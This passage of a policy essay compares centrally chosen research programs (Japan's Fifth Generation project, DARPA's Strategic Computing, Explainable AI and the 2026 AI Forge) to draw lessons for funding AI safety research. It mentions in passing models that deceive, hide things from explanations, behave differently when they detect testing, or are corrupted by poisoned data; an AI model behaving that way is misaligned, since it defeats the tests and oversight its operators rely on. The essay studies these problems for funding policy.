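The total of about ¥54 billion, or roughly $330 million at the exchange rates JIPDEC used, includes an eleventh year that MITI added for evaluation and improvements. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives nearly the same sum in yen but converts it to $417 million, using a later exchange rate when the yen was stronger.

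MITI had originally wanted to spend about twice as much. MITI expected companies to contribute, but they refused, according to Cusumano's *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (1989). The companies were formally partners in ICOT, but MITI covered the whole research budget. Only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, seemed to show much enthusiasm.

Cusumano attributes the refusal both to the research, which was difficult and had no immediate commercial use, and to how the work was organized, which made it hard for any company to get ahead of the others. In earlier projects, a small central staff drew up plans and contracted the work out, so each company could use the money to support its own research. ICOT put most of the researchers in shared laboratories with common targets. Sharing research this way spreads knowledge well, but it gives each participant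 little reason to fund the work.

The Fifth Generation project is an unusually clear case of a state funding research that firms would not. But that doesn't show that the research was worth funding. Companies turn down projects whose benefits would go to others as well as projects they expect to fail, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied. Japanese companies were working on other kinds of AI in their own laboratories, including neural networks, so they were not avoiding AI as a whole.

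### Logic programming and parallel inference

Most computer programs list the steps the machine should carry out. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose a program contains two facts, that Aiko is Ken's parent and that Ken is Yumi's parent, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Yumi's grandparent, the computer looks for Yumi's parent, finds Ken, then looks for Ken's parent and finds Aiko. The same program can also find Aiko's grandchildren.

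ICOT rated its machines by how many logical inferences they performed per second. The plan called for a prototype with about 1,000 processors that would perform between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second.

The processors were to share the work. If the database lists two parents for Yumi, one processor can look for the mother's parents while another looks for the father's. ICOT began with Prolog, an existing logic language, but Prolog follows one possibility until it fails, then backs up to try the next. When hundreds of processors run together, some have to wait for results that others have not produced yet, and Prolog had no way to express this.

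ICOT therefore designed a new language, KL1. Every rule in KL1 has a guard, a condition that must hold before the computer can use the rule. If the data for checking the guard has not arrived, the processor waits. Once a guard succeeds, the computer commits to that rule and discards the alternatives. This made it much easier to coordinate many processors, but programmers lost Prolog's automatic search. Haridi and Sundstrom, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, write that ICOT only partly succeeded in recreating Prolog's style of programming in KL1 and so could not make good use of much of its early work on natural language.

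KL1 also let ICOT divide the project between one group that designed hardware specifically to run KL1 and another that wrote software in it. That was convenient, but it meant the hardware and software were of little use without each other.

### What ICOT built

The first machine was a workstation called the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), which researchers used to write logic programs. ICOT produced about 100. The PSI made about 35,000 inferences per second, exceeding the target ICOT had based on the fastest logic programming system at the time. A second model was about ten times as fast, with a cabinet one-sixth the size.

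In the final stage, ICOT and its contractors built five versions of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) and an operating system for them, PIMOS. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) put PIMOS at about 133,000 lines of KL1 and reported that the project reached 100 million inferences per second. That was the bottom of the planned range, but about 300 times the speed of the second PSI. Some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, which had been far from certain in advance.

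ICOT also demonstrated programs for proving theorems and for legal reasoning. It made much less progress on some of the plan's more ambitious goals, such as computers that people without special training could program easily. Cusumano found only limited progress on this by late 1989, and the hardware was one or two years behind schedule. ICOT had made up most of that delay by 1992.

### What the evaluators found

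In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign scientists to evaluate the project. They attended its conference, watched demonstrations, took part in a workshop and wrote individual reports. They did not test the machines against competing ones.

Few of the evaluators were outsiders. Keith Clark and Ehud Shapiro both wrote evaluations, and ICOT had developed KL1 after studying one language by Clark and Steve Gregory and another by Shapiro. Bibel had lectured at the 1981 conference and admitted to possible bias. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, disclosed having spent a year at ICOT on a grant for visiting researchers.

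Shapiro (1992) wrote that the workshop seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. A "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask MITI to extend ICOT's life. Shapiro didn't think the speakers had coordinated, and acknowledged that they might have agreed simply because their opinion was sensible. But because their field depended on the project, they had a strong reason to praise it and no reason to invent faults, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

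The criticisms were fairly consistent. Tick reports that most foreign researchers admired the project's vision and thought it had fallen short mainly in hardware, which could not compete with commercial machines. Michard (1992) came from a different field and had never dealt with ICOT directly before. In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Michard admired the machine and the language but was less impressed by the applications, because researchers elsewhere had developed similar ones on ordinary computers.

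Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, used the project as a case study in how to organize research and asked whether the usual explanations of why companies cooperate applied to it. Combining different companies' strengths seemed to matter less than in earlier Japanese consortia. A temporary institute with borrowed staff worked well, since Japanese researchers rarely changed employers and would otherwise have had few chances to learn from each other. Odagiri and colleagues thought it most important that the project spread the knowledge it created, but they doubted that it could be a model for future projects.

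### Why companies made little use of the results

The machines had lost their advantage by the time they were ready. Clark (1992) told ICOT in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that the PSI surely had no market, because new Prolog software ran about as fast on $5,000 workstations. Those workstations also came with the Unix tools that many programmers depended on. American computers built for the AI language LISP had failed for the same reason.

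Bibel, who defended special-purpose machines, admitted that they faced this problem. Suppose a special-purpose machine runs logic programs three times as fast as an ordinary computer of the same date, but takes four years to develop. If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, they will be four times as fast by the time the machine is finished, and it will already be slower than they are. ICOT's designers would have needed a much larger speed advantage or a much shorter schedule.

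ICOT's software might still have been useful, but it ran only on ICOT's hardware. MITI released it free to everyone, which was generous by the standards of industrial research. Haridi and Sundstrom welcomed the decision but thought it should have come sooner, since outside researchers could have found problems while there was time to fix them. ICOT had lent machines to other research organizations, which made little effective use of them. Gallaire noted in *Report on FGCS Project* that people who wanted the free software lacked both computers to run it on and a full specification of KL1, so most people could not use the results in practice even though they were legally free to. ICOT partly solved this in a two-year follow-on project by producing a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers, as Uchida (1994) describes in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*.

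The participating companies were better placed than anyone to use the technology, and Gallaire was disappointed that they didn't. He wondered whether too little effort had gone into winning their real support, but found this hard to judge from a distance and thought that several parties shared the responsibility. In an earlier MITI project on pattern recognition, the companies developed the parts themselves, a government laboratory combined them, and Toshiba and Fujitsu went on to sell related products, including machines that read addresses for the post office. With ICOT, by contrast, the companies mostly had to wait for their engineers to come back and persuade their colleagues. Fujitsu did develop a Prolog-based tool for finding reusable software, but in 1989 Cusumano could not yet see a clear market for such products.

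Japanese companies probably weren't slow to adopt AI. Stanford University News Service reported that Sekisui estimated it was saving about $8 million a year with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to practical problems. Edward Feigenbaum, who led an American study of the technology in Japan, found few barriers to its adoption there. Sekisui had a practical use for its system, while ICOT's staff wrote their demonstrations in what Shapiro called an "artificial setup". Shapiro thought the people who needed an application should develop it.

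### Whether the project failed

The project is usually judged a failure because it had no commercial success. Bibel agreed that it failed by that standard, calling its economic impact up to 1992 "probably close to zero". Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject the standard because they argue that MITI never intended the project to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community. They judged it by its influence on academic research, its spillovers abroad and its ability to overcome the reasons firms neglect basic research, and concluded that it had succeeded. A year later, writing with Odagiri, they were more cautious about repeating it.

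ICOT's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was already making this defense in 1984, when he told Creative Computing that nobody needed a national project for short-term benefits because individual companies could handle those. But he also predicted that the real impact would be on personal computers. In 1982 Shapiro understood the goal as integrated systems suited to the major computer applications of the next decade. Ten years later Shapiro recalled that believers in the project had expected that by then they would have proved the superiority of logic programming beyond doubt and that commercial applications would be well on their way. The project succeeded in much of its basic research but failed at its commercial aim, which its supporters had taken seriously.

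The other main defense of the project is that it trained people. Bibel credited it with teaching hundreds of young researchers about the latest information technology and putting them in contact with colleagues abroad. Haridi and Sundstrom pointed out that some had learned to design machines in which many processors share consistent copies of the same data, which was where the commercial market was heading. These benefits are plausible, but all three reviewers were writing in 1992, before anyone could follow the engineers' later careers. Training alone would also be an expensive justification, since the project spent about ¥540 million for each of the roughly 100 engineers Ishikawa counts.

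Bibel proposed comparing the world after the project with the world as it would have been without it. That is the right comparison, but Bibel relied on personal judgment to make it. Without ICOT, the companies would have employed the same engineers on something else, and they would have learned from that too.

### Responses in Britain and Europe

Other governments reacted long before there were results to judge. Britain started the Alvey program, a five-year plan for joint research by companies and universities, and the European Commission set up a larger one called ESPRIT. The US Strategic Computing program also drew some inspiration from Japan. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, cites an estimate that some 20 national programs followed the Japanese announcement.

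This was the opposite of the crowding out that Kyle and colleagues found in disease research. Other funders can cut back there because a malaria drug helps their people whoever develops it. In computing, governments expected Japan's gains to hurt their own industries, so they raised their spending to keep up.

Some of the new money went to work that had been neglected. Michard recalled that before the project, policymakers and industry regarded logic programming and AI as "research toys". In *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92*, Overbeek credits Japan's commitment with producing sizable logic programming projects in the United States, Europe and Korea. These projects brought in extra funders, but the funders were not entirely independent, since they were partly following Japan's judgment. If Japan had chosen the wrong subject, some of them would have made the same mistake.

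Ray, who had helped evaluate Alvey, was skeptical about copying Japan's methods. Alvey met research targets and built lasting links between British companies and universities, but its main evaluation found that the industry became less competitive during the program. Market shares fell, and foreign owners bought all or part of several major firms. Ray argues that Western governments had misunderstood the earlier Japanese projects they admired, in which companies kept competing and generally did not share knowledge that was close to a product. The Fifth Generation project departed from that approach, so governments that imitated it were copying something Japan had not yet tested.

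### Ten years on one approach

Choosing logic programming in 1981 was reasonable. Treleaven argues that there was no alternative at the time because neural networks, programs loosely modeled on connected brain cells, were "a good seven years away". This is slightly overstated, since many AI researchers used LISP. An American panel that reviewed ICOT's progress through 1987 worried that it was not directly pursuing LISP or neural networks. But choosing LISP might have turned out no better, given what happened to the LISP machines.

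ICOT's later decisions are harder to defend. By Treleaven's own reckoning, neural networks became a real option around 1988 or 1989, just as ICOT was entering its final stage, which took 45% of the money. Haridi and Sundstrom date the shift from special-purpose to general-purpose hardware to 1985. ICOT had then spent only about ¥8 billion of its eventual ¥54 billion, but it still went on to build the PIMs.

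ICOT replaced Prolog with KL1 after some criticism and dropped an early plan to develop new chips, but both changes stayed within logic programming on dedicated machines. MITI could also reconsider the project regularly, since it negotiated the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year and the project had three stages. But the stages set the order in which ICOT would build things, and nobody had specified what result would make MITI stop or switch to another approach.

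Haridi and Sundstrom considered a fixed project period "extremely counter-creative". They wanted funding for each stage to depend on progress in the previous one, with new goals that took account of changes outside the project. They thought ICOT advanced the field in its first two stages and spent most of the last four years building what it had already designed. Arrow similarly advised starting with several lines of research and dropping the weaker ones as results come in.

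MITI had already seen this problem in a ¥7.5 billion project it sponsored from 1976 to 1981, in which 17 companies were to develop an automated software factory. The companies wrote tools for PL/I, a language that never became widely accepted, and for batch processing, in which programmers submit a whole job and wait for the result. By the end of the project, most programmers preferred to work interactively at a terminal. Cusumano concluded that the project could have changed course with more flexible planning.

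Logic programming was ICOT's entire portfolio, but MITI as a whole was less committed to it. From 1985 the ministry also backed Sigma, a program with about ¥25 billion from public and private sources to spread conventional Unix programming tools.

Some of the evaluators saw ICOT's persistence as a strength. Gallaire recommended that any new research center stick to one type of technology, and Bibel praised ICOT for keeping its long-range goals unchanged. Clark suspected that most countries would have ended such a project well before its ten years were up. They have a point, because nobody could have used one-year grants to build PIMOS and the machines it ran on. But a funder can give a team enough time to finish something without deciding ten years ahead what the team will build.

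### A similar bet on one safety method

If a government spent ten years of AI safety funding on a single method, such as one technique for interpreting a model's internal workings, researchers would develop their tools for the kind of model in use when they started. If AI companies then moved to a different design, the tools might no longer work, just as ICOT's software was of little use to people with ordinary workstations. Even without such a change, a method tested only on a government laboratory's own models might not work on commercial ones.

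The government would probably also take longer to notice that the bet was failing. Clark could compare the PSI with a $5,000 workstation on speed and price. Safety methods have no equally clear test, so the government would have to rely on expert opinion. After several years of concentrated funding, many of those experts would owe their careers to the method, like some of the people at ICOT's workshop. A mistake could also do more harm than wasting money on an unsuccessful computer, because a company could release a dangerous system after trusting a safety method that only appeared to work.

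Trying other approaches early need not cost much. ICOT's initial stage took about 15% of its budget. With the same total budget, a funder could have run an initial stage of that size for each of three approaches and had ¥29 billion left for the most promising one. That is much less than the ¥46 billion ICOT spent on its later stages, though Clark asked whether ICOT had needed to build five PIMs. Safety researchers already have several methods to choose from, so a government could not argue, as Treleaven did on MITI's behalf, that there was no alternative.

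A long funding commitment would be easier to justify if it went to people instead of a method. Researchers who expect to lose their jobs when a method fails have a strong reason to keep defending it. With ten years of secure funding, they could drop the method and use what they had learned on the next one.

Outside users could also help expose weaknesses early. Shapiro proposed that ICOT invite applications from research groups around the world and pay about 50 of them to use or improve its software for their own purposes. This would have cost ¥500 million a year, or about 7% of ICOT's 1991 budget, but Shapiro suggested it only in June 1992, when the project had less than a year left.

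## DARPA's programs on AI and interpretability

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also spends government money on goals that officials set, but it gives individual officials far more freedom than Japan's planners had. One official can design a program, choose the teams and stop funding those that do badly. DARPA has funded AI in this way for decades. In the 1980s, it tried to build intelligent machines through its Strategic Computing program. Starting in 2017, it funded interpretability research through its Explainable AI program, and in 2026 it invited universities to work on interpretability and related safety problems through AI Forge.

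### How a DARPA program works

The Department of Defense founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union surprised the United States by launching the Sputnik satellite. Sixty years later, about 100 program managers oversaw roughly $3 billion a year in outside research, according to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and two colleagues, 2018). Most of the paper's figures come from ARPA-E, a smaller energy research agency that Congress modeled on DARPA, because DARPA has rarely let researchers into its archives. Azoulay, Fuchs and their two colleagues had all worked on an official review of ARPA-E.

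A program at either agency goes through roughly the same steps.

1. The agency hires a scientist or engineer from a university, a company or another part of government, usually for three to five years. It can ignore the normal civil service hiring rules and pay more.

2. The new program manager looks for a problem that matters to the agency's mission and that nobody is tackling properly. DARPA's managers ask military staff what they need and bring scientists together to suggest ways of providing it. At ARPA-E this can take 18 months of a three-year term.

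3. The manager pitches the program to the agency's leaders. At DARPA, both the office director and the agency's director have to approve it.

4. The manager picks the teams. DARPA's managers don't have to consult outside reviewers, and they sometimes introduce researchers to each other and assemble a team themselves.

5. The teams report every quarter. The manager can change their budgets and milestones, or end a project early.

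Azoulay and colleagues call the second step "bottom-up" because the ideas come from program managers rather than the agency's leaders. For the researchers who apply, though, the topic is chosen top-down, since the funder has already specified the problem, sometimes very precisely. For example, when ARPA-E started a program on storing electricity in 2010, applicants had to show that their idea could eventually cost $100 per kilowatt-hour.

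These agencies differ most from ordinary research funders in the fourth step. ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals, but its managers can overrule them. About half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded if it had simply taken the proposals with the best average scores. The managers also chose more proposals on which the reviewers disagreed. This is encouraging given Sah and Stiglitz's work, in which a panel that insists on broad agreement turns down most unfamiliar projects. But it does not show that the managers chose better than the reviewers would have, because nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have turned out.

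A manager who can stop projects early loses less money on risky ones that fail. Suppose a manager plans to give ten teams $1 million a year each for three years. Stopping four clearly failing teams after the first year would free $8 million for the other six. In practice, ARPA-E's managers extended projects and raised budgets more often than they cut them, but projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early.

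DARPA is therefore only partly centralized. It has one source of money and chooses the topics, but its hundred managers have different backgrounds and make many decisions separately. They all need approval from the same director, though, so a director with no interest in a subject can keep it out of the whole agency.

### Where the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues think DARPA's approach suits only research that has a mission with measurable goals. They doubt it would work for the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the human brain. Interpretability has much the same problem. Researchers can count the parts of a model they have labeled, but that count doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior they understand. A program manager would need a narrower target, such as predicting which new tasks a model will fail at, and could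 then stop funding any team whose method predicted failures no better than ordinary testing.

They also think the technology should be at an early stage, when it exists but is little explored and has a lot of room to improve. Interpretability of large AI models probably meets this condition. The DARPA model is a poor fit for basic research with no practical aim and for small improvements to established products.

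The final condition is that something obstructs the normal route from laboratory to market. New energy technologies often need a lot of capital before anyone can show that they work at full scale. In defense, secrecy rules may prevent a company from selling a product to other customers. National security is also a public good, as is much AI safety research.

The freedom that makes the model attractive also causes its weaknesses. The model depends heavily on hiring good managers, who usually leave before anyone can tell whether their programs worked, so a bad program may not harm their careers. Researchers also give up some control over their own work. Azoulay and colleagues cite earlier research on the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that lets its scientists change direction freely. That research found that these scientists published more high-impact papers than similar scientists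 with NIH grants for predefined projects. At DARPA, the manager does much of the exploring, so teams have less room to correct the mistake if the manager has misjudged the subject.

DARPA's method is also hard to evaluate overall. Its reputation rests on a few enormous successes, including the internet and GPS. One such success can outweigh many failures, but people chose these examples in hindsight, and there is no similar agency without program managers to compare it with.

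### Strategic Computing

Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research in the hope of producing machines that could see, hear, speak and think. Japan's Fifth Generation project helped persuade Congress to pay for it. The main history is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before it was finished. It never gave the historians full access to its records, but they got many documents from former employees' attics and basements.

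Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the program as a pyramid. Better chip-making facilities would lead to faster chips, which would go into computers with many processors working at once. Those computers would run new AI software, which would make intelligent machines possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the plan in Washington by promising specific military products: a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force fighter pilots, and a battle management system for the navy. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn considered such promises close to pointless because nobody could predict what the research would produce. Cooper also saw the uncertainty but thought DARPA would not get a bigger computing budget without making the promises.

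DARPA spread the work much more widely than Japan did. By 1987 it was paying for 153 projects at 91 institutions. Some of the projects produced useful results. For example, the navy's Pacific fleet was routinely monitoring the readiness of its ships with an AI system that could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours.

Firms were willing to fund some of this work. Lockheed and McDonnell each paid half the cost of their research on the pilot's assistant because they expected it to help them win the contract for the next fighter aircraft. DARPA's money may have let them do more of that research, or do it sooner, but they already had a commercial reason to do some of it.

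The program never received the money in its original plan. Roland and Shiman give these sums for its middle years. The 1986 figure excludes $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing center at Syracuse University.

| Fiscal year | Planned ($ million) | Available ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

Over the four years, the program got about a quarter less funding than planned. Part of the 1985 shortfall came from moving some of the chip research to another defense office. Most of the later cuts had little to do with how the research was going. Congress reduced military research spending in 1985, and a new deficit law then forced further cuts across the government. President Reagan exempted his missile defense program, so other defense research had to be cut more.

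DARPA's leaders had also changed. Cooper left in 1985, and James Tegnalia, who replaced him for some months, cared more about weapons than computers and doubted parts of the program. The next director, Robert Duncan, especially favored a plan for an aircraft that would fly into the stratosphere. The plan received $100 million in 1987, about as much as all of Strategic Computing.

AI research did fairly well at first. Its 1986 budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, but its 1987 budget was $22.9 million. The budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million during 1986, and to $20.7 million in 1987. The AI managers spread their cuts evenly, so Carnegie Mellon University got one self-driving vehicle instead of five. Stephen Squires, who managed computer design, cut the building of prototypes by less than 4% and everything else by 86%, including the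 software tools that people would need to program the new machines.

The larger move away from AI came after 1988, when a new program in high-performance computing split off with much of the funding. By the early 1990s the main goal was faster supercomputers and networks. In *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book, John Alic called this "a far stretch from advancing machine intelligence".

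This was partly a sensible response to evidence. The AI software of the time needed huge amounts of common-sense knowledge that nobody knew how to supply, while computers with many processors were improving quickly. DARPA dropped weak parts of its program and built on the stronger ones, more readily than ICOT did in Japan.

But the way DARPA made its cuts also spoiled the test of its original idea. Each layer of the pyramid depended on the ones below it. The battle management and driverless vehicle projects were supposed to get powerful new parallel computers, but some never arrived. When those projects fell short of their aims, it was hard to know how much was due to the AI and how much to the missing hardware. A safety program could have the same problem if a budget cut took away the computing power its researchers were using to develop methods for large models.

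Staff turnover made the plan harder to keep coherent. The computing office had six technical and managerial officers in the early summer of 1983, and none of them was still there four years later. Roland and Shiman, quoted by Alic, counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program. Short appointments bring in new ideas and make it easier to abandon old ones, but a ten-year plan may pass through three or four people who each understand it differently.

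### The Explainable AI program

Explainable AI, or XAI, was a much smaller program with a narrower aim. By the mid-2010s neural networks had become very good at tasks such as recognizing objects in pictures, but users often could not tell why a network had given a particular answer. David Gunning, a DARPA program manager, planned XAI to help users decide when to trust a system. The program began in 2017 and ran for four years.

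Eleven teams from universities and companies developed AI systems that could explain their decisions. A twelfth, at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory helped evaluate the results. Oregon State University's team received $6.5 million. If the other ten development teams got similar amounts, the eleven together received a little over $70 million.

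The teams worked on two kinds of task. In one, an analyst used an AI system to sort through images or other data and had to decide which of its suggestions to accept. In the other, a person worked with an autonomous system, such as a simulated drone, and had to judge when to rely on it. To explain an answer, some systems produced a heat map of the parts of an image that had influenced it most. Others gave reasons in words or showed similar examples.

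XAI required tests on people, which was unusual. In a typical study, one group used an AI system with explanations and another used the same system without them. Researchers compared how well the two groups did the task, how much they trusted the system, and how accurately they could predict what it would do. About 12,700 people took part over the four years, most of them without a researcher's guidance.

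Gunning and three colleagues who had managed or evaluated the program reported in a 2021 retrospective that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations did not always improve users' performance. Explanations made little difference on easy tasks, and complicated explanations could take so much effort to understand that they hindered users. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. Gunning and his colleagues found no single method that worked for every user and task.

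The finding that people like explanations is not reassuring by itself, because a convincing but false explanation could make them trust a bad system more. The tests of whether users could predict the system's behavior are better evidence, but they mostly concerned everyday mistakes, and none could show whether an explanation would reveal that a system was deliberately hiding something.

XAI was an effective way to fund neglected work. Few companies had large interpretability teams in 2017, and the program supported many groups at once and released much of their software openly. But the teams had designed most of their methods for systems that classify an image or choose an action, and large language models became the center of AI research just as the program was ending. A heat map can show which pixels led a network to classify an image as a dog, but it is much less useful for explaining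 a model that writes several pages and uses other software along the way.

DARPA's later plans reflect this change. *AI Forge*, the agency's guide for university teams, says that many current methods show only that some feature mattered, and it calls for tests of what causes a model's behavior. It also says that because AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, people need to explain a whole sequence of actions, not just one output.

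Some of XAI's work did carry over. David Bau and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used part of its money to study networks that generate pictures. They found small groups of units that corresponded to objects such as trees, and switching off the tree units removed trees from the pictures. Within a few years, Bau and others were using related experiments to find where a language model stored particular facts. The lessons about people should last too, because a busy analyst will struggle with a complicated explanation whatever kind of model it describes. The researchers who learned to do this work probably had more lasting value than the software for explaining image classifiers.

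### AI Forge

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA lead a new research program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA would collaborate with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST. The three bodies announced AI Forge on June 1, 2026.

DARPA justifies the program much as Nelson and Arrow justified public research in general. It argues that the AI problems most important for national security have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies concentrate on other things and leave these problems "underfunded and under-explored". It gives no spending figures. The claim is plausible for some of the military requirements it lists, such as connecting AI securely to old equipment or meeting strict certification standards. It is less obvious for interpretability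 as a whole, since AI companies do some of that research themselves. DARPA promises to complement rather than duplicate their work, and hopes that early results will persuade companies to invest in the same subjects.

Companies also helped to choose the problems. In January 2026 DARPA brought eight leading AI companies together with chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and they agreed on a list of 15 challenges, five for each subject. The AI control challenges concern keeping systems reliably within their operators' intentions. Those on adversarial robustness concern systems that must keep working while someone is attacking them, for example by slipping harmful material into their training data. The five on interpretability ask researchers to

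- find which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, and predict how they will behave under stress;
- trace failures that appear only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals;
- automate the explanation of models without producing fluent explanations that are wrong;
- show how an AI agent formed its goals and plans and chose its actions;
- check scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts.

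The companies' involvement has clear advantages, because they know where their models fail and university researchers rarely have access to the largest models or enough computing power to study them. But a company has little reason to propose a problem whose solution might show that its main product is unsafe to sell. Requiring agreement among so many participants also makes it harder for an unusual subject to get onto the list. There is no sign that the companies kept anything off it, but outsiders would find that difficult to detect.

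DARPA tells companies that the program will let them draw on the country's best university researchers for shared problems. In effect, the public will pay for results that every company can use. This is a good use of public money if the companies would otherwise have left the work undone. If they would have paid for it themselves, public funding crowds out private funding.

DARPA intends to revise the challenges every six months and has already done so once. By October 2026, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the website GovSignals runs for the program, listed nine challenges instead of the original 15. Checking the scientific results of advanced AI, which had fit somewhat awkwardly under interpretability, had moved to a fourth subject called AI assurance. AI Forge is therefore much less likely than ICOT was to keep working toward an outdated goal. The more serious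 risk for AI Forge is that its goals will change too quickly, since the list may change five times before a team finishes a problem that takes three years to solve.

### How AI Forge chooses projects

The awards are small and short. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects lasting up to a year and costing between $750,000 and $3 million or more, with several awards each year. Nearly 130 universities responded. In the first round the organizers capped each budget at $1.5 million, excluding computing, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Even ten awards of that size would cost $15 million a year before computing, while Strategic Computing averaged $100 million a year in 1980s dollars, which were worth more.

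AI Forge also departs from the usual DARPA method in who makes the decisions. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, collects the applications, and a governing council selects some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. A program manager, Matthew Marge, leads AI Forge for DARPA, but the published procedure doesn't give Marge the personal power to back a proposal that others dislike. Azoulay and colleagues consider that power central to the DARPA model.

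Each university can submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge. A researcher with an unusual idea therefore has to win over colleagues at the university before the council sees it. As in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, the extra approval makes unfamiliar work less likely to get through. A university with dozens of AI researchers gets no more entries than one with a handful, although its staff can join proposals that other universities lead. Rejected teams can revise their ideas and try again in later rounds, so some of those ideas should eventually succeed.

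One-year projects are quick to stop because the money runs out. They suit a team that has a promising method and needs a large model to test it on. They are much less suitable for starting a new line of research or for supporting a doctoral student, who needs several years of funding. ARPA-E's projects typically last three years, which gives a manager time to see early results and put more money into the best projects.

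The rules on openness are good. Winning teams should release their work under a permissive open-source license, which lets anyone use and adapt it, and DARPA told universities that could not accept shared intellectual property not to respond. Participation is more restricted, since only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and foreign researchers without permanent residency need approval to take part. These restrictions probably matter because so many researchers in the field work outside their home countries.

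It is too early to judge the research. In August 2026, after applications for the first round had closed, the program's website showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects and no published results, though the counter may have been out of date.

### Safety problems that soldiers have

A funder with a military mission tends to choose the safety problems that soldiers have. Some of these are urgent, but they are not representative of everything that could go wrong with AI. AI Forge mostly treats a system as safe if it does what its operator intends and resists attack. The public also needs protection from systems that do what their operators want, such as tools for making fake intimate images of other people. None of the 15 original challenges is mainly about this kind of misuse.

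DARPA's military mission can also lead it to decide a question before the research begins. One of the robustness challenges concerns AI systems that keep learning after the military deploys them. An enemy could gradually corrupt such a system by feeding it misleading data. In its guide, DARPA states that the benefits of continual learning in military operations outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make it secure. A funder without a military mission might have first asked whether anyone should rely on a system that can change after its safety tests.

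One reply is that most of the methods would have general uses. A way to identify which mechanism inside a model causes it to deceive people should be as valuable to a hospital as to an army. AI Forge also calls for tests that still predict real behavior when a model can tell it is being tested, which every AI developer needs. The military was the main customer for computers in DARPA's early years but no longer is, and the guide mostly covers general-purpose models of the kind that companies sell to everyone.

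DARPA's history gives this reply some support. The internet grew out of one of its networks, though it took about three decades to reach the general public. Strategic Computing is less encouraging. Thinking Machines, which built some of the program's best-known computers, sold about 90% of them to federal agencies and defense contractors before going bankrupt. Alic could find few civilian uses of the program's results by 2003, but thought more might follow.

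How far military research spreads depends partly on politics. During the Vietnam War, Congress required all military research to have a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function, and DARPA turned toward shorter-term weapons work. In the mid-1980s Saul Amarel, then head of DARPA's computing research, argued that its plans should also serve broader national goals. Between 2001 and 2008 DARPA's director, Tony Tether, concentrated on getting discoveries into military use, and the share of the agency's money going to university researchers fell by half. AI Forge is open and fairly general in 2026, but a new director could narrow it without changing its name.

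Secrecy can hinder research even when everyone wants to cooperate. In the 1980s, Carnegie Mellon researchers were developing an AI system for the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. They had no security clearances, so navy staff removed all the secret information before sending each new version back to them. The researchers had to invent data and guess what the real information looked like. AI Forge avoids this problem by limiting itself to unclassified research, but its teams may never see the most serious failures of military AI.

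The reply is convincing about methods but much weaker about which problems get attention. A good technique for interpreting models will be useful to civilians whoever pays for it, so DARPA's funding is worth having. But a government would be mistaken to count that funding as covering AI safety in general. A second defense agency would probably choose many of the same problems for the same reasons, while a civilian agency might notice problems that DARPA has no reason to look for. The NSF could fill that role, but in AI Forge it works from the same list of challenges as DARPA.

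## Who should choose the topic

AI Forge invites universities to work on problems that DARPA, the military and the AI companies have already chosen. The government could instead let researchers propose the problems. The US Air Force has run both kinds of competition at the same time, with public money and the same reviewing procedure, so it offers a cleaner comparison than DARPA and Japan's ministry. Comparing those two can't show which approach is better, because they also differ in staff, budgets and aims.

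### The Air Force's two kinds of competition

The Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982, gives federal research money to small companies. The Air Force's share was worth $664 million in 2018, according to a research summary from the Cato Institute. Air Force staff traditionally decided what they wanted and invited companies to develop it. One topic was an affordable conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

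*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. The study is not fully independent, because Rathje works for the Air Force and Howell held an unpaid Defense Department post to do the research. However, it uses scores that the Air Force never publishes.

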